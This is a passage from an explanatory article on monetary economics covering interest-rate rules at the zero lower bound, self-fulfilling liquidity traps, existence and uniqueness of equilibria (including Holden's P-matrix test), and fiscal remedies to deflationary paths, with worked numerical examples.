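| Production needs money only | about 5 weeks | −1.7% to 7.7% | just over half a year |
| Production needs money and labour | about 9 weeks | 0.5% to 8% | about 8 years |
| Money and labour, with a rule that never reaches zero | about 9 weeks | low of 1.07% | about 16 years |

Benhabib and colleagues attribute the cycles to two opposing forces. When inflation rises, a central bank that responds to past inflation does not raise its rate at first, so the real interest rate falls, much as it would under passive policy. By the time the nominal rate catches up, output has moved further from its normal level, and the swings widen. Far from the target, the way firms set prices begins to keep the swings from growing indefinitely.

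In the third model, the unintended steady state is at 0.72% inflation, just under the low point of the cycle. As the lag lengthens slightly, the cycle grows until it touches that steady state. A path then leaves the unintended steady state, circles the target and returns. With a still longer lag this loop breaks, and Benhabib and colleagues conjecture that a path from the target to the unintended steady state replaces it. They rule out a path in the opposite direction numerically, but they haven't proved that the conjectured path exists.

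The cycles appear only for a narrow range of lags. In the third model, the shortest and longest average lags at which cycles were found differ by less than a day. In the second, they differ by about five days, excluding cycles that would require a negative interest rate. Estimates for the Federal Reserve imply an average lag of about 24 weeks, far outside either range. Other cycles may exist, but for realistic lags the conjectured slide into the trap is a more serious concern than the cycles.

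A central bank can also respond to its own previous interest rate. If the coefficient on last period's rate is below one, the rule is equivalent to responding to past inflation, and the same problems arise. If it is above one, the target is always locally determinate, and the cycles don't emerge as they do under the other rules. This analysis uses a linear rule with no floor on the interest rate, so it doesn't rule out a slide into a liquidity trap.

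Some paths are even more irregular. In *Chaotic Interest Rate Rules*, Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2004) prove that Taylor-type rules can produce chaotic dynamics, and show that this also happens in calibrated economies. They find that the fiscal policies economists have proposed against liquidity traps are unlikely to prevent such dynamics.

### One steady state, many paths

All the slides described so far end at the unintended steady state, which exists only because the rule has a floor. In the discrete example, removing the floor would eliminate the slides. On the path from 1.9%, the bank would have to set an interest rate of −1.77% in period 9. People could then make unlimited profits by borrowing at that rate and holding cash, so no equilibrium can include that step. Since the earlier forecasts are correct only if the later ones are, neither this path nor any other that starts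 below the target can be an equilibrium.

Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe showed in their 2009 article that this reasoning doesn't carry over to every economy. They return to the model with flexible prices and continuous time, in which money makes consumption more valuable, and remove the bound from the rule:

$$R = R^* + \phi(\pi - \pi^*), \qquad R^* = r + \pi^*, \qquad \phi > 1.$$

As before, $\lambda = L(R)$, so the household's saving condition becomes an equation for the interest rate:

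$$\dot R = \frac{L(R)}{L'(R)}\,[\,r + \pi - R\,].$$

The rule implies that $\pi = \pi^* + (R - R^*)/\phi$. Substituting this turns the bracket into $\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}(R - R^*)$, and so

$$\dot R = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,\frac{L(R)}{L'(R)}\,(R - R^*).$$

Both $1-\phi$ and $L'$ are negative, so the factor in front of $(R - R^*)$ is positive. The only steady state is $R = R^*$, with inflation on target. But if the interest rate starts slightly below $R^*$, it keeps falling.

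Whether the interest rate reaches zero depends on how fast it falls as it gets close. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe assume that $L'(R)/L(R)$ grows without bound in absolute value as $R$ approaches zero, which makes $L/L'$ approach zero. The fall therefore slows, and the interest rate gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, so the bank never has to keep its promise to set a negative rate. There is one such path for every initial rate between zero and $R^*$.

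A particular form of preferences gives an explicit solution. If household satisfaction is $c^{1-b}m^{b}$, where $c$ is consumption, $m$ is money holdings and $b$ is a number between zero and one, then $L/L' = -R/b$. The solution is

$$\frac{1}{R(t)} = \frac{1}{R^*} + \left(\frac{1}{R(0)} - \frac{1}{R^*}\right)e^{kt}, \qquad k = \frac{R^*}{b}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\phi}\right).$$

If $R(0)$ equals $R^*$, the term in brackets is zero and the interest rate never moves. If $R(0)$ is any lower, the term grows exponentially and drives the rate towards zero. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe choose $b = 0.0102$ to match the amount of money Americans held, with a target interest rate of 6% a year. With these values, an interest rate that starts at 5.94%, which is 1% below the target, halves in a little over two years.

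Inflation on these paths approaches $\pi^* - R^*/\phi$, or about −0.67% in the worked example. At that inflation rate, the Fisher equation requires an interest rate of 1.33%, but the actual rate is close to zero, so the limit is not a steady state. Households accept a real return of 0.67% instead of their usual 2% because their money holdings grow without limit. This growth raises the value they place on goods at a rate approaching 1.33% a year, which makes up for the lower return on saving. At an interest rate of exactly zero, they would want an infinite amount of money.

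This economy therefore has exactly one steady state, which is locally determinate, and infinitely many equilibrium paths that lead away from it.

The article finds the same kind of path in discrete time and in an example with sticky prices. The sticky-price example is rather strained, because as the interest rate approaches zero, people work more and more until, in the limit, they have no leisure.

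### When money demand rules these paths out

The 2009 result depends on how people value money, and Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe give two common assumptions under which it fails.

If money and consumption enter preferences separately, the value of consumption depends only on consumption, which is fixed, so $\lambda$ is constant and $R = r + \pi$ at every moment. A linear active rule without a floor satisfies that equation only at the target, so the interest rate must be $R^*$ at all times. Many studies of interest-rate rules assume this separability. Aruoba and Schorfheide do so in their larger model and cite Ireland (2004) as empirical support. If they are right, the slides with a single steady state lose much of their practical importance, although the discrete path from 1.9% remains as long as the rule has a floor.

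The other is satiation, meaning that beyond some amount people want no more money, even at a zero interest rate. Money holdings then stop growing as the interest rate falls, and $L'/L$ remains bounded. The fall in the interest rate no longer slows enough near zero, so the rate would reach zero in finite time. It could not stay there, because at zero people hold all the money they want and $\lambda$ is constant, which requires inflation of $-r$. But the rule sets a zero rate only when inflation is $\pi^* - R^*/\phi$, which is higher. In the example, the economy would need inflation of −2% and −0.67% at the same time.

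So the slides without a second steady state require that people want ever more money as the interest rate approaches zero, and that the extra money keeps raising the value of consumption fast enough. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe express the second requirement as the condition that $u_{mm}/u_{cm}$ goes to zero as money holdings $m$ go to infinity. Here $u_{mm}$ is the change in the value of an extra unit of money as people hold more money, and $u_{cm}$ is the corresponding change in the value of an extra unit of consumption. Standard preferences with a constant elasticity of substitution between money and consumption meet this condition.

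If the rule again includes a floor, the interest rate can be zero at inflation of −2% as well as at −0.67%. The two conditions then no longer conflict, so even with satiation there are again paths on which the interest rate falls to zero in a finite time.

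## How many solutions exist when the economy is hit by shocks

The slides toward low inflation can start without a shock. Most studies of the zero lower bound instead begin with a sudden fall in demand that is large enough to push the interest rate to its floor for a while. Even if everyone expects the economy to return to its inflation target later, the equations can have one, two or no solutions while the shock lasts.

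### A temporary fall in demand

The standard setting is the three-equation New Keynesian model. Let $x_t$ be the percentage gap between output and its normal level. Inflation $\pi_t$ is now measured from its target, and the interest rate $i_t$ from its normal level $\mu$, so the rate reaches zero when $i_t = -\mu$. The equations are

$$x_t = E_t x_{t+1} - \sigma\,(i_t - E_t\pi_{t+1}) - s_t,$$
$$\pi_t = \kappa x_t + \beta E_t \pi_{t+1},$$
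$$i_t = \max\{-\mu,\; \phi\,\pi_t\}.$$

In the first equation, households spend less when the real interest rate is high, and $\sigma$ measures how readily they postpone spending. In the second, firms raise prices when output is high or when they expect inflation. The third is an active interest-rate rule with a floor.

The shock $s_t$ is a fall in households' desire to spend. It equals $s$ at the start, continues each period with probability $p$, and never returns once it ends. A shock with $p = 0.7$ lasts about 3.3 quarters on average.

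Most researchers look for a minimum state variable solution, in which inflation and output depend only on the current shock. They then take one constant value while the shock lasts. If the economy returns to target afterwards, the correct forecast during the shock is $p\pi$ for inflation and $px$ for output. Substituting these forecasts into the equation for firms gives a supply line,

$$x = \frac{1-\beta p}{\kappa}\,\pi .$$

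The other two equations give a demand curve with two arms:

$$x = -\frac{\sigma(\phi-p)\,\pi + s}{1-p}\ \text{ above the floor},\qquad x = \frac{\sigma\mu + \sigma p\,\pi - s}{1-p}\ \text{ at the floor}.$$

On a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis and output on the vertical axis, the supply line slopes up through the origin, and the demand curve is shaped like a tent. To the right of its peak, the demand curve slopes down because the bank raises the real interest rate when inflation rises. To the left, the nominal rate is stuck at zero, so lower inflation means a higher real rate and less spending. A larger shock moves the whole demand curve down.

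If the left side of the tent is flatter than the supply line, the two cross exactly once, however far down the tent moves. If the left side is steeper, they cross twice when the peak is above the supply line and never when it is below. The slope of the left side is $\sigma p/(1-p)$, so which case applies depends on persistence.

Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *A Step Towards a Solution to the Confidence-Driven Liquidity Trap Morass*, bring together the results for a threshold persistence $\bar p$ and a threshold shock size:

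| | Small shock | Large shock |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence below $\bar p$ | one solution, above the floor | one solution, at the floor |
| Persistence above $\bar p$ | two solutions, one at the floor | no solution |

Gauti Eggertsson (2011) analysed the single solution at low persistence. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn (2014) analysed the case with two solutions, and interpreted the one at the floor as a trap that people enter because a sunspot makes them pessimistic. The case with no solution received much less attention until Ascari and Mavroeidis worked out when it arises in *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment* (2021).

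### One case with numbers

Ascari and Mavroeidis list the parameter values that Mertens and Ravn used: $\beta = 0.99$, $\sigma = 1$, $\kappa = 0.4479$ and a normal interest rate of 1% a quarter, which matches the 4% a year in the earlier worked example. This example keeps the earlier coefficient of 1.5 and uses $p = 0.7$ and a shock of 0.5% of output.

The supply line is $x = 0.685\,\pi$. Above the floor, demand is $x = -(0.8\pi + 0.5)/0.3$, and the two lines cross where inflation is 0.50 points below target. The rule then implies a cut of 0.75 points, which leaves the rate at 0.25%, above the floor as assumed. At the floor, demand is $x = (0.5 + 0.7\pi)/0.3$, and the lines cross where inflation is 1.01 points below target. The rule then implies a cut of 1.52 points, but the bank can cut by only 1, so the rate is zero, as assumed. Both solutions satisfy every equation. With a target of 2%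 a year, inflation is about zero in the first solution and about −2% a year in the second.

The table gives other combinations, with all figures in percent per quarter except output.

| $p$ | Shock | Inflation, from target | Output, from normal | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.22 | −1.65 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −2.02 | −1.39 | 0 |
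| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −1.01 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | none | none | none |

With a shock of 0.8, neither crossing is a solution. The crossing above the floor would need a cut of 1.19 points, which is more than the bank can make. The crossing at the floor would put inflation only 0.40 points below target, and under the rule the bank would then cut by 0.61 points, leaving the rate above zero.

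The trap exists at $p = 0.7$ even when the shock is zero. People expect a slump to continue each quarter with probability 0.7, and that expectation alone produces the slump. A larger shock makes the trap milder, whereas a larger fall in demand normally makes a slump deeper.

Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023), in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*, explain this reversal by the feedback from expected income. At the floor, output during the shock is

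$$x = \frac{\sigma\mu - s}{1 - p\nu}, \qquad \nu = 1 + \frac{\sigma\kappa}{1-\beta p}.$$

If people expect output to be 1% lower for as long as the shock lasts, they cut their current spending by $p\nu$ percent, partly because they expect to earn less and partly because lower expected inflation raises the real interest rate. With $p = 0.4$, $p\nu$ is 0.70, so each round of pessimism is smaller than the one before and the process converges. With $p = 0.7$, $p\nu$ is 1.72, so each round is larger than the one before. The formula still gives a value in this case, but its denominator is negative, so a larger shock raises output.

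The threshold $\bar p$ is the persistence at which $p\nu$ equals one. For these parameters it is 0.52, which corresponds to a shock that lasts about two quarters on average. It rises to 0.87, or nearly eight quarters, if $\kappa$ is 0.02, a value that Ascari and Mavroeidis take from work by Florin Bilbiie. The classification depends heavily on how quickly prices respond to demand. Even eight quarters is short compared with the spells at the floor in Japan, the euro area and the United States, and Ascari and colleagues conclude that a trap caused by a shock to fundamentals cannot last that long under rational expectations. But these durations are averages, and an unlucky economy can remain at the floor much longer than people expected at the start.

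The choice between the two solutions matters for policy because government spending at the floor raises private consumption in Eggertsson's case but lowers it in the trap that Mertens and Ravn studied.

These counts apply when the economy must return to target. If it is also allowed to end in the unintended steady state, there are two solutions at low persistence and up to four at high persistence.

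### When a solution exists and is unique

For the shock used here, Ascari and Mavroeidis give an exact condition for existence. The normal interest rate $\mu$ must not be negative, and one of two further requirements must hold. Let

$$\theta = \frac{(1-p)(1-\beta p)}{p\,\sigma\kappa}.$$

Either $\theta$ exceeds one, which is the same as $p < \bar p$, or the shock must satisfy

$$s \le \sigma\mu\left[1 - \frac{p(1-\theta)}{\phi}\right].$$

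In the numerical case, $\theta$ is 0.29 and the bound is 0.67, so the model has solutions for a shock of 0.5 but not for a shock of 0.8. A larger coefficient $\phi$ raises the bound slightly, but never above $\sigma\mu$.

Their general test covers shocks with any finite number of possible values. Each value of the shock is a state, and in each state the interest rate is either at the floor or above it. Two states therefore give four combinations, and in each combination the model is a linear system with its own matrix. By a theorem that Christian Gourieroux and colleagues proved in 1980, exactly one minimum state variable solution exists, whatever the size of the shocks, if and only if the determinants of all these matrices have the same sign.

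The tent shows why signs matter. A continuous line made of straight pieces that all slope upward takes every value exactly once. If one piece slopes up and another down, the line takes some values twice and others never. With several unknowns, the determinant replaces the slope.

Even the simple model with only the Fisher equation and the kinked rule fails this test. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a shock that continues with probability 0.7, the four determinants are 0.4, −0.35, −0.8 and 0.7. Ascari and Mavroeidis prove that the three-equation model with a two-state shock passes only if the coefficient is below one. With the numbers used here and $p = 0.7$, the coefficient has to be below 0.49.

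This is almost the reverse of the Taylor principle. An active rule makes the target locally determinate but fails the test for existence and uniqueness, because the interest-rate floor makes the demand curve tent-shaped. A passive rule can pass, but only because the test is limited to minimum state variable solutions. Passing is therefore not a reason to prefer a passive rule, which still allows infinitely many other paths near the target.

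A model with an active rule has a solution only if the size of the shocks is limited, but most estimated models draw their shocks from unbounded distributions. With several shocks, the largest tolerable value of one depends on the current and past values of the others, so economists must also drop the usual assumption that shocks are independent. Limiting the shocks also brings back multiplicity, since $k$ possible states can produce up to $2^k$ solutions, or 1,024 for ten states.

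Ascari and Mavroeidis suggest that models with no solution may be missing policy tools other than the interest rate. Large enough bond purchases can partly substitute for a negative rate and restore a solution. Murakami, Shchapov and Zhang (2026) argue in *Restoring Existence and Uniqueness with Simple Fiscal Policy* that simple fiscal rules can restore both the existence and uniqueness of a solution.

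### Less rational forecasters

The feedback that removes the solution depends on people correctly forecasting how long the slump will last. Ascari and colleagues weaken this assumption in two ways.

In one version, people ignore the current shock and forecast that inflation and output will equal their long-run averages. If the shock eventually ends for good, those averages are the values at the target. A shock of 0.8 with $p = 0.7$ then lowers inflation by only 0.21 points and output by 0.48%, and the interest rate stays above zero. A solution exists for shocks of any size and persistence, because pessimism about the near future never feeds back into spending. These forecasts are correct on average over the long run but wrong every quarter while the shock continues, so they are not self-consistent in the sense used so far.

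In the other version, people forecast correctly but give the future too little weight. Households multiply expected output by $M$ and expected inflation by $N$, and firms multiply expected inflation by $M_f$, where none of these numbers exceeds one. A unique solution exists for every shock if

$$(1-M)(1-M_f\beta) > \sigma\kappa N .$$

With $\kappa = 0.02$ and $N = 1$, this condition holds for $M = 0.9$ and $M_f = 0.8$. With the Mertens and Ravn value of $\kappa$, it fails by a wide margin for the same weights. Modest short-sightedness is therefore enough only when prices respond weakly to demand. When there are several fully rational solutions, learnability can be used to select among them.

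### A shock that must end by a known date

The trap at the floor also disappears if people know a date by which the shock will be over. Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup keep the probability $p$ but limit the shock to at most $\ell$ periods.

They solve the model backwards. In the last period in which the shock can occur, everyone knows that inflation and output will return to normal next period. Current conditions cannot affect those forecasts, so the left side of the tent becomes flat and the supply line crosses demand once. That crossing determines the forecasts made one period earlier, when supply and demand again cross once, and so on back to the first period. Inflation and output now change from period to period while the shock lasts, and exactly one path exists for every $p$, $\ell$ and shock size they consider.

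In the numerical case with $p = 0.7$, this method gives the following values for inflation in the first quarter of the shock, in points below target.

| Maximum duration in quarters | Shock of 0.5 | Shock of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 3.96 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 12.08 |

With a shock of 0.5, the path approaches the milder of the two constant solutions. The trap never appears, no matter how distant the final date is. Deflation in the trap is self-fulfilling only because people always expect it may continue for another period, and a final date breaks that chain of forecasts.

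With a shock of 0.8, where no constant solution exists, there is one path for each maximum duration. But a longer maximum makes the initial slump deeper without limit, and a 12-point fall in inflation within a quarter is not a believable account of any recent recession. Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup acknowledge this, call it a puzzle, and argue that researchers should use fairly short maximum durations when persistence is high. The path is unique for a given maximum, but in this range it depends strongly on a date that nobody can observe.

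The path is also unique only once the final steady state is chosen. Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup prove that one path leads back to target and one leads to the unintended steady state, where the rate remains at the floor throughout. With a shock of 0.5 and a maximum of four quarters, inflation starts 0.43 points below target on the first path and 2.89 points below it on the second. The shock and the equations are the same on both, so the difference comes entirely from where people expect the economy to settle. The result also covers only shocks that happen once. In models where pessimism can recur, traps driven by expectations can survive.

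### Holden's theorem

*Existence and uniqueness of solutions to dynamic models with occasionally binding constraints* (Holden, 2022) gives a test for any model that is linear apart from the floor. The test assumes perfect foresight and, as before, that the economy returns to a chosen steady state.

A small example shows how expectations alone can take the economy to the floor and back. Suppose the real interest rate is 2%, the inflation target is zero, and the bank responds to last period's inflation as well as to the current rate:

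$$i_t = \max\{0,\; 2 + 2\pi_t - 0.75\,\pi_{t-1}\}.$$

Here $i_t$ is the actual interest rate, and the Fisher equation is $i_t = 2 + \pi_{t+1}$. If inflation was zero in period 0, it can stay at zero forever, or it can follow this path.

| Period | Inflation | Rate before the floor applies | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.00 | −6.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
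| 4 | −0.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Inflation halves its distance from target each period, and every forecast is correct. Unlike the slide from 1.9% to −2%, this path converges to the target, so a fully credible long-run target does not rule it out.

In period 1 the floor holds the interest rate 6 points above the rule. Holden treats that gap as if the bank had announced a rate increase of the same size. In this model, adding one point to the rule lowers inflation so much that the actual rate falls by a third of a point. If the gap is $y$, the actual rate is therefore $2 - y/3$. One solution has no gap and a rate of 2%. Because adding to the rule lowers the actual rate, there is also a second solution, with a gap of 6 points and a rate of zero.

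The general test does the same for several periods at once. Let $q$ be the list of interest rates that would occur without a floor, and $y$ the list of gaps that the floor creates. The matrix $M$ contains the responses to announced increases. Its first column gives the effect on the interest rate in every period of adding one point to the rule today, its second column the effect of news that the bank will add one point next period, and so on. A solution must satisfy

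$$i = q + My,\qquad i \ge 0,\qquad y \ge 0,$$

and in each period either $i$ or $y$ must be zero, since the floor creates a gap only when the rate is at it. Mathematicians call this a linear complementarity problem. It has exactly one solution for every $q$ if and only if $M$ is a P-matrix.

A P-matrix is a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. A principal minor is the determinant left after deleting any set of rows together with the columns of the same numbers. For two periods,

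$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix}$$

is a P-matrix if $a > 0$, $d > 0$ and $ad - bc > 0$. The conditions on $a$ and $d$ mean that an announced increase must raise the rate in the period for which the bank announces it. The third condition concerns what happens when the floor binds in both periods. Compare

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2\\ -2 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

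and let the interest rate without a floor be 1% in both periods. The determinant of $M_1$ is 0.75, so it is a P-matrix, and the only solution has no gaps and a rate of 1%. The determinant of $M_2$ is −3. There, $y = (0,0)$ gives rates of 1% and 1%, but $y = (1,1)$ gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ in each period, which also satisfies every condition. Each increase raises the rate in its own period but lowers it by twice as much in the other, so expecting the floor to bind in both periods is enough to make it bind.

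The simple model of the Fisher equation and a rule that responds only to current inflation fails too, but barely. With a coefficient of 1.5 its matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.67\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and all three minors are zero. If the real interest rate is positive in both periods, there is still only one path back to target. If a shock brings next period's real rate to exactly zero, there are infinitely many, and if it makes that rate negative, there are none. The P-matrix condition is always sufficient for uniqueness. It is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of present and foreseen shocks.

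The three-equation model with a zero inflation target passes this test, although Mertens and Ravn found two solutions in the same kind of model. The results are compatible because Holden counts only paths that leave the floor by some definite date, whereas the trap of Mertens and Ravn can continue past any given date. The model's passing also depends on the zero target. With a positive target, firms that have not changed their prices for some time fall behind the others, and the resulting spread of prices carries over from one period to the next, which is enough to produce several paths. In a 2016 draft, Holden constructed one that stays at the floor for 17 quarters and then recovers, the shortest such spell that could be found in that model.

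Holden finds that a price-level target restores a single path even if the central bank responds only weakly to deviations from it. This is because the bank must allow extra inflation after prices fall, and firms that expect this inflation are less willing to cut prices now.

Relaxing the strong assumption of perfect foresight does not remove the extra paths. Holden shows that a model with several perfect-foresight paths usually also has a continuum of solutions under uncertainty, in which the economy switches at random between the neighbourhoods of those paths. The assumption that the economy eventually returns to the target steady state affects the count more. Holden defends it with survey and market evidence that people expect inflation to return to target. The slide in inflation from 1.9% to −2% satisfies every equation of its model, but tests that assume a return to target exclude it.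 When the P-matrix condition holds, exactly one path therefore returns to target, but the economy may not take that path.

### Self-fulfilling volatility

Linear models leave out the effect of risk on saving, and that effect can create further equilibria. Khorrami and Mendo (2024), in *Fear, Indeterminacy, and Policy Responses*, study the New Keynesian model in continuous time without making it linear. Households that fear large swings in their income save more today. Their consumption is then low now and on average grows faster later. If $v$ is the volatility of output, the expected rate of change of the output gap $x$ is

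$$i - \pi - r + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 .$$

The last term is a risk premium. Linearising the model removes it, so neither the determinant test nor the P-matrix test can detect its effect.

Without the premium, an aggressive rule eliminates slumps much as it eliminates deviations of inflation. When output is low, the bank cuts the interest rate, which lowers expected growth. Output would then have to keep falling without limit, and economists discard such explosive paths. With the premium, people can coordinate on enough volatility to offset the cut. Growth then turns positive when output is very low, so output no longer has to fall without limit. The fear that caused the slump is correct because output is volatile. Khorrami and Mendo prove, for the case of completely rigid prices, that such slumps are possible under any conventional rule, however strongly the bank responds to output. The mechanism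 works only in recessions, because in a boom the premium would push output further above normal.

A rule that also cuts the interest rate in response to the risk premium can restore uniqueness, subject to a technical restriction on how volatility behaves in extreme slumps and booms. But the rule may have to set rates arbitrarily far below zero, so it fails if rates have any floor. With a floor, for every initial level of output at or below normal, there is at least one equilibrium that does not explode. Khorrami and Mendo find that some fiscal policies eliminate the volatility.

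With rigid prices and the interest rate at its floor of zero, the expected change in output is $-r + v^2/2$, where $r$ is the real rate and $v$ is the volatility of output. This is positive only if $v^2$ exceeds $2r$. For a real rate of 2% a year, $v$ must be above 20% a year, which is several times the volatility of output in any rich economy and closer to that of share prices. In the numerical example without a floor, where the central bank responds only mildly to output, volatility is lower but still about 10% a year when output is 5% below normal. These equilibria are a gap in proofs of uniqueness that rely on linear models, but to explain actual recessions, the simple version would need far more volatility than economies have shown.

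## Whether the extra paths can be ruled out

Economists usually keep only the path that stays near the target. If Cochrane is right that this choice is only a convention, an active rule leaves inflation as undetermined as a fixed interest rate does. Some defenders reply that people would never expect the other paths. Others add a promise to the interest-rate rule to remove them.

### Exploding prices and exploding wealth

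A household that plans well does not pile up wealth it will never spend. In economic models, this is the transversality condition, which requires the present value of the household's future wealth to shrink to zero as one looks further ahead. The condition rules out any path on which real wealth grows forever at the real interest rate or faster, since the household could consume more today and never run short. It does not limit price growth in this way, because if prices and incomes both double every year, people can buy what they bought before and have no reason to change their plans.

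Part of household wealth is government debt, so Cochrane checks what happens to the debt when inflation leaves the target. If the government always collects a surplus equal to the real interest on its debt, the real value of the debt stays constant on every path, and its present value shrinks at the real interest rate. The transversality condition therefore holds whether inflation stays at 2%, rises without limit or falls to −2%.

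Hyperinflations have happened, so economists cannot dismiss the rising paths as impossible. The paths that fall below the target do not explode. McCallum (2008), in *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, accepts that the transversality condition does not rule out explosive inflation. He proposes keeping only the paths that people could learn to forecast, a criterion that Cochrane (2009) rejects.

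Michael Woodford defended the usual choice on other grounds in a 2003 book. He argued that expected inflation determines inflation today, so the economy can leave the target only if people expect inflation even further from it. A small accident would not easily cause that, and people may settle on the target because it is the only equilibrium in its neighbourhood. Cochrane answers that the equations do not show which way causation runs, and that a small event can reasonably change forecasts a lot, just as anyone who sees a waiter trip expects the plates to crash. He also asks why it should be reasonable to forecast 2% inflation forever but not a slow decline from 1% to near zero. Woodford's argument makes leaving the target seem less likely, but it does not prove that the target is the only equilibrium.

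### Stopping a path and excluding it

Governments have ended many inflations, often by tying their currency to a foreign one and repairing their budgets, but a promise to do so would not necessarily remove the inflationary paths. Take the path under the active rule where inflation starts at 3%, then rises to 3.5%, 4.25% and 5.38%. Suppose the government promises to freeze the price level once inflation has passed 5%. In period 3, when inflation is 5.38%, people expect zero inflation from the next period on, so the Fisher equation requires an interest rate of 2%.

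If the central bank drops its rule and accepts 2%, every equation holds in every period. So although the government has stopped the inflation, the path is still an equilibrium, and people who expected that path from the start were right.

If the bank keeps to its rule, it sets a rate of 9.06% in period 3. The rate cannot be both 2% and 9.06%, so the two policies contradict each other and there can be no equilibrium in that period. The earlier forecasts relied on that period, so the whole path is ruled out. A contradiction in any other single period along the path would also rule it out.

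Cochrane concludes that such proposals can exclude a path only by threatening a state in which markets cannot clear at some date and no equilibrium can form, which he calls a threat to "blow up the economy". He doubts that people believe governments would do this when they have tested ways to stop an inflation. He also doubts that governments could do it, because a government that freely exchanges money for gold at a fixed price cannot also hold interest rates at hyperinflation levels. He finds similarly conflicting policies in proposals by Woodford and by Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe, though there the conflict lasts only one period.

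The government can avoid this dilemma by promising to return prices at once to their original level. By period 3 prices would be about 17% above that level, so they would have to fall by almost 15%, and the Fisher equation would require an interest rate of about −13%. Nobody lends at that rate when cash pays zero, so prices cannot rise that far. The government can keep this promise if it has the taxes to back its money, and Britain did something similar when it returned to gold at the old parity after wars. Cochrane does not think anyone expects a government to do this today.

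In *Monetary Rules, Determinacy and Limited Enforcement*, Barthélemy and Mengus (2018) assume the opposite, that nobody can fully enforce a policy rule. They find that this rules out diverging inflation paths, so the Taylor principle is sufficient after all. But people can then rationally expect several different policies, and in general no rule can bring them back to expecting that rule.

### Deficits that grow in a deflation

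The fiscal remedy does not change the interest-rate rule. In *Avoiding Liquidity Traps* (2000; journal version 2002), Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe have the government announce that it will cut taxes as inflation falls. Near the unintended steady state, the cuts are so large that the public finances become unsustainable.

Suppose the government owes 100 dollars in bonds and money. In the unintended steady state of the worked example, the interest rate is zero and prices fall by 2% a year. If the government collects no taxes beyond what it spends, it still owes 100 dollars a year later, but those dollars buy 2% more. The real value of the debt grows at 2%, which is also the real interest rate, so its present value stays at 100 forever. This cannot be an equilibrium, because households would be holding wealth that they never spend but would rather spend.

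Under passive fiscal policy, the government instead collects enough to retire 2% of its debt each year. The debt's real value then stays constant, the household's condition holds, and the trap remains an equilibrium.

More generally, let total government liabilities grow at a rate $k$ in dollars. Their real value grows at $k - \pi$, and households discount it at the real interest rate $R - \pi$. The present value therefore grows at

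$$(k - \pi) - (R - \pi) = k - R.$$

The government can satisfy the condition at the target and violate it in the trap by setting $k$ between the two interest rates, which are 4% and 0% in the example. All figures in the table are in percent a year, and the last three columns are growth rates.

| Fiscal policy | Inflation | Interest rate | Liabilities in dollars | Real value | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
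| Taxes cover real interest | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Balanced budget | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Balanced budget | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Liabilities grow at 3% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Liabilities grow at 3% | −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A balanced budget, in which taxes just cover the interest on the bonds, is enough to remove the trap here because the interest rate falls to zero. In the American calibration with the smooth rule, the rate in the trap is 2.5%, so liabilities would have to grow faster than 2.5% but more slowly than 6%, the interest rate at the target.

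Benhabib and colleagues state the general rule as $\tau + Rm = \alpha(\pi)\,a$. Here $\tau$ is taxes, $Rm$ is the interest that the government saves by issuing money instead of bonds, and $a$ is the real value of its liabilities. The present value of liabilities at time $t$ is then

$$a(0)\,e^{-\int_0^t \alpha(\pi_s)\,ds}.$$

It shrinks to zero at the target, where $\alpha$ is positive, and grows without bound in the trap, where $\alpha$ is negative. Because the condition concerns the distant future, the rule removes every path that ends in the trap, including the one that starts at 1.9%, and also works when prices are sticky. It does not remove paths above the target, where the interest rate exceeds $k$.

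For the remedy to work, people must believe that the government would keep borrowing through an endless deflation while the central bank kept following its rule. Cochrane points out that this policy does not lift the economy out of the trap. If it did, a path into the trap and back out would be an equilibrium. He also offers a more sympathetic reading, in which the fiscal rule applies from the start, so people who see inflation slip to 1.9% already hold more wealth than future taxes will absorb. They try to spend the excess, which pushes inflation back up at once.

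On that reading, the government could keep its promise, but the reading is hard to reconcile with American experience. After 2008 the United States had zero interest rates and deficits of $1.5 trillion. If people had expected such a response, inflation should never have fallen. Cochrane infers that either the economy was not on a slide or people did not believe the government would let its debt explode.

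A popular alternative for Japan in the 1990s was to print money. Benhabib and colleagues show that the result depends on fiscal policy. If taxes are passive, a switch to steady money growth leaves self-fulfilling deflations in place and may make them worse. The switch can rule them out if the government also commits to a path for its bonds that does not depend on prices and never makes it a net lender. The money it has issued then keeps its present value as the interest rate approaches zero, so these paths again violate the household's condition. In the worked example, money would have to grow by between zero and 2% a year.

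### A recession that nobody has to live through

Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, dispute the claim that ruling out a path requires an impossible policy. In their model, the central bank follows an active Taylor rule while inflation stays within a range, and announces that it will switch to controlling money growth if inflation leaves that range.

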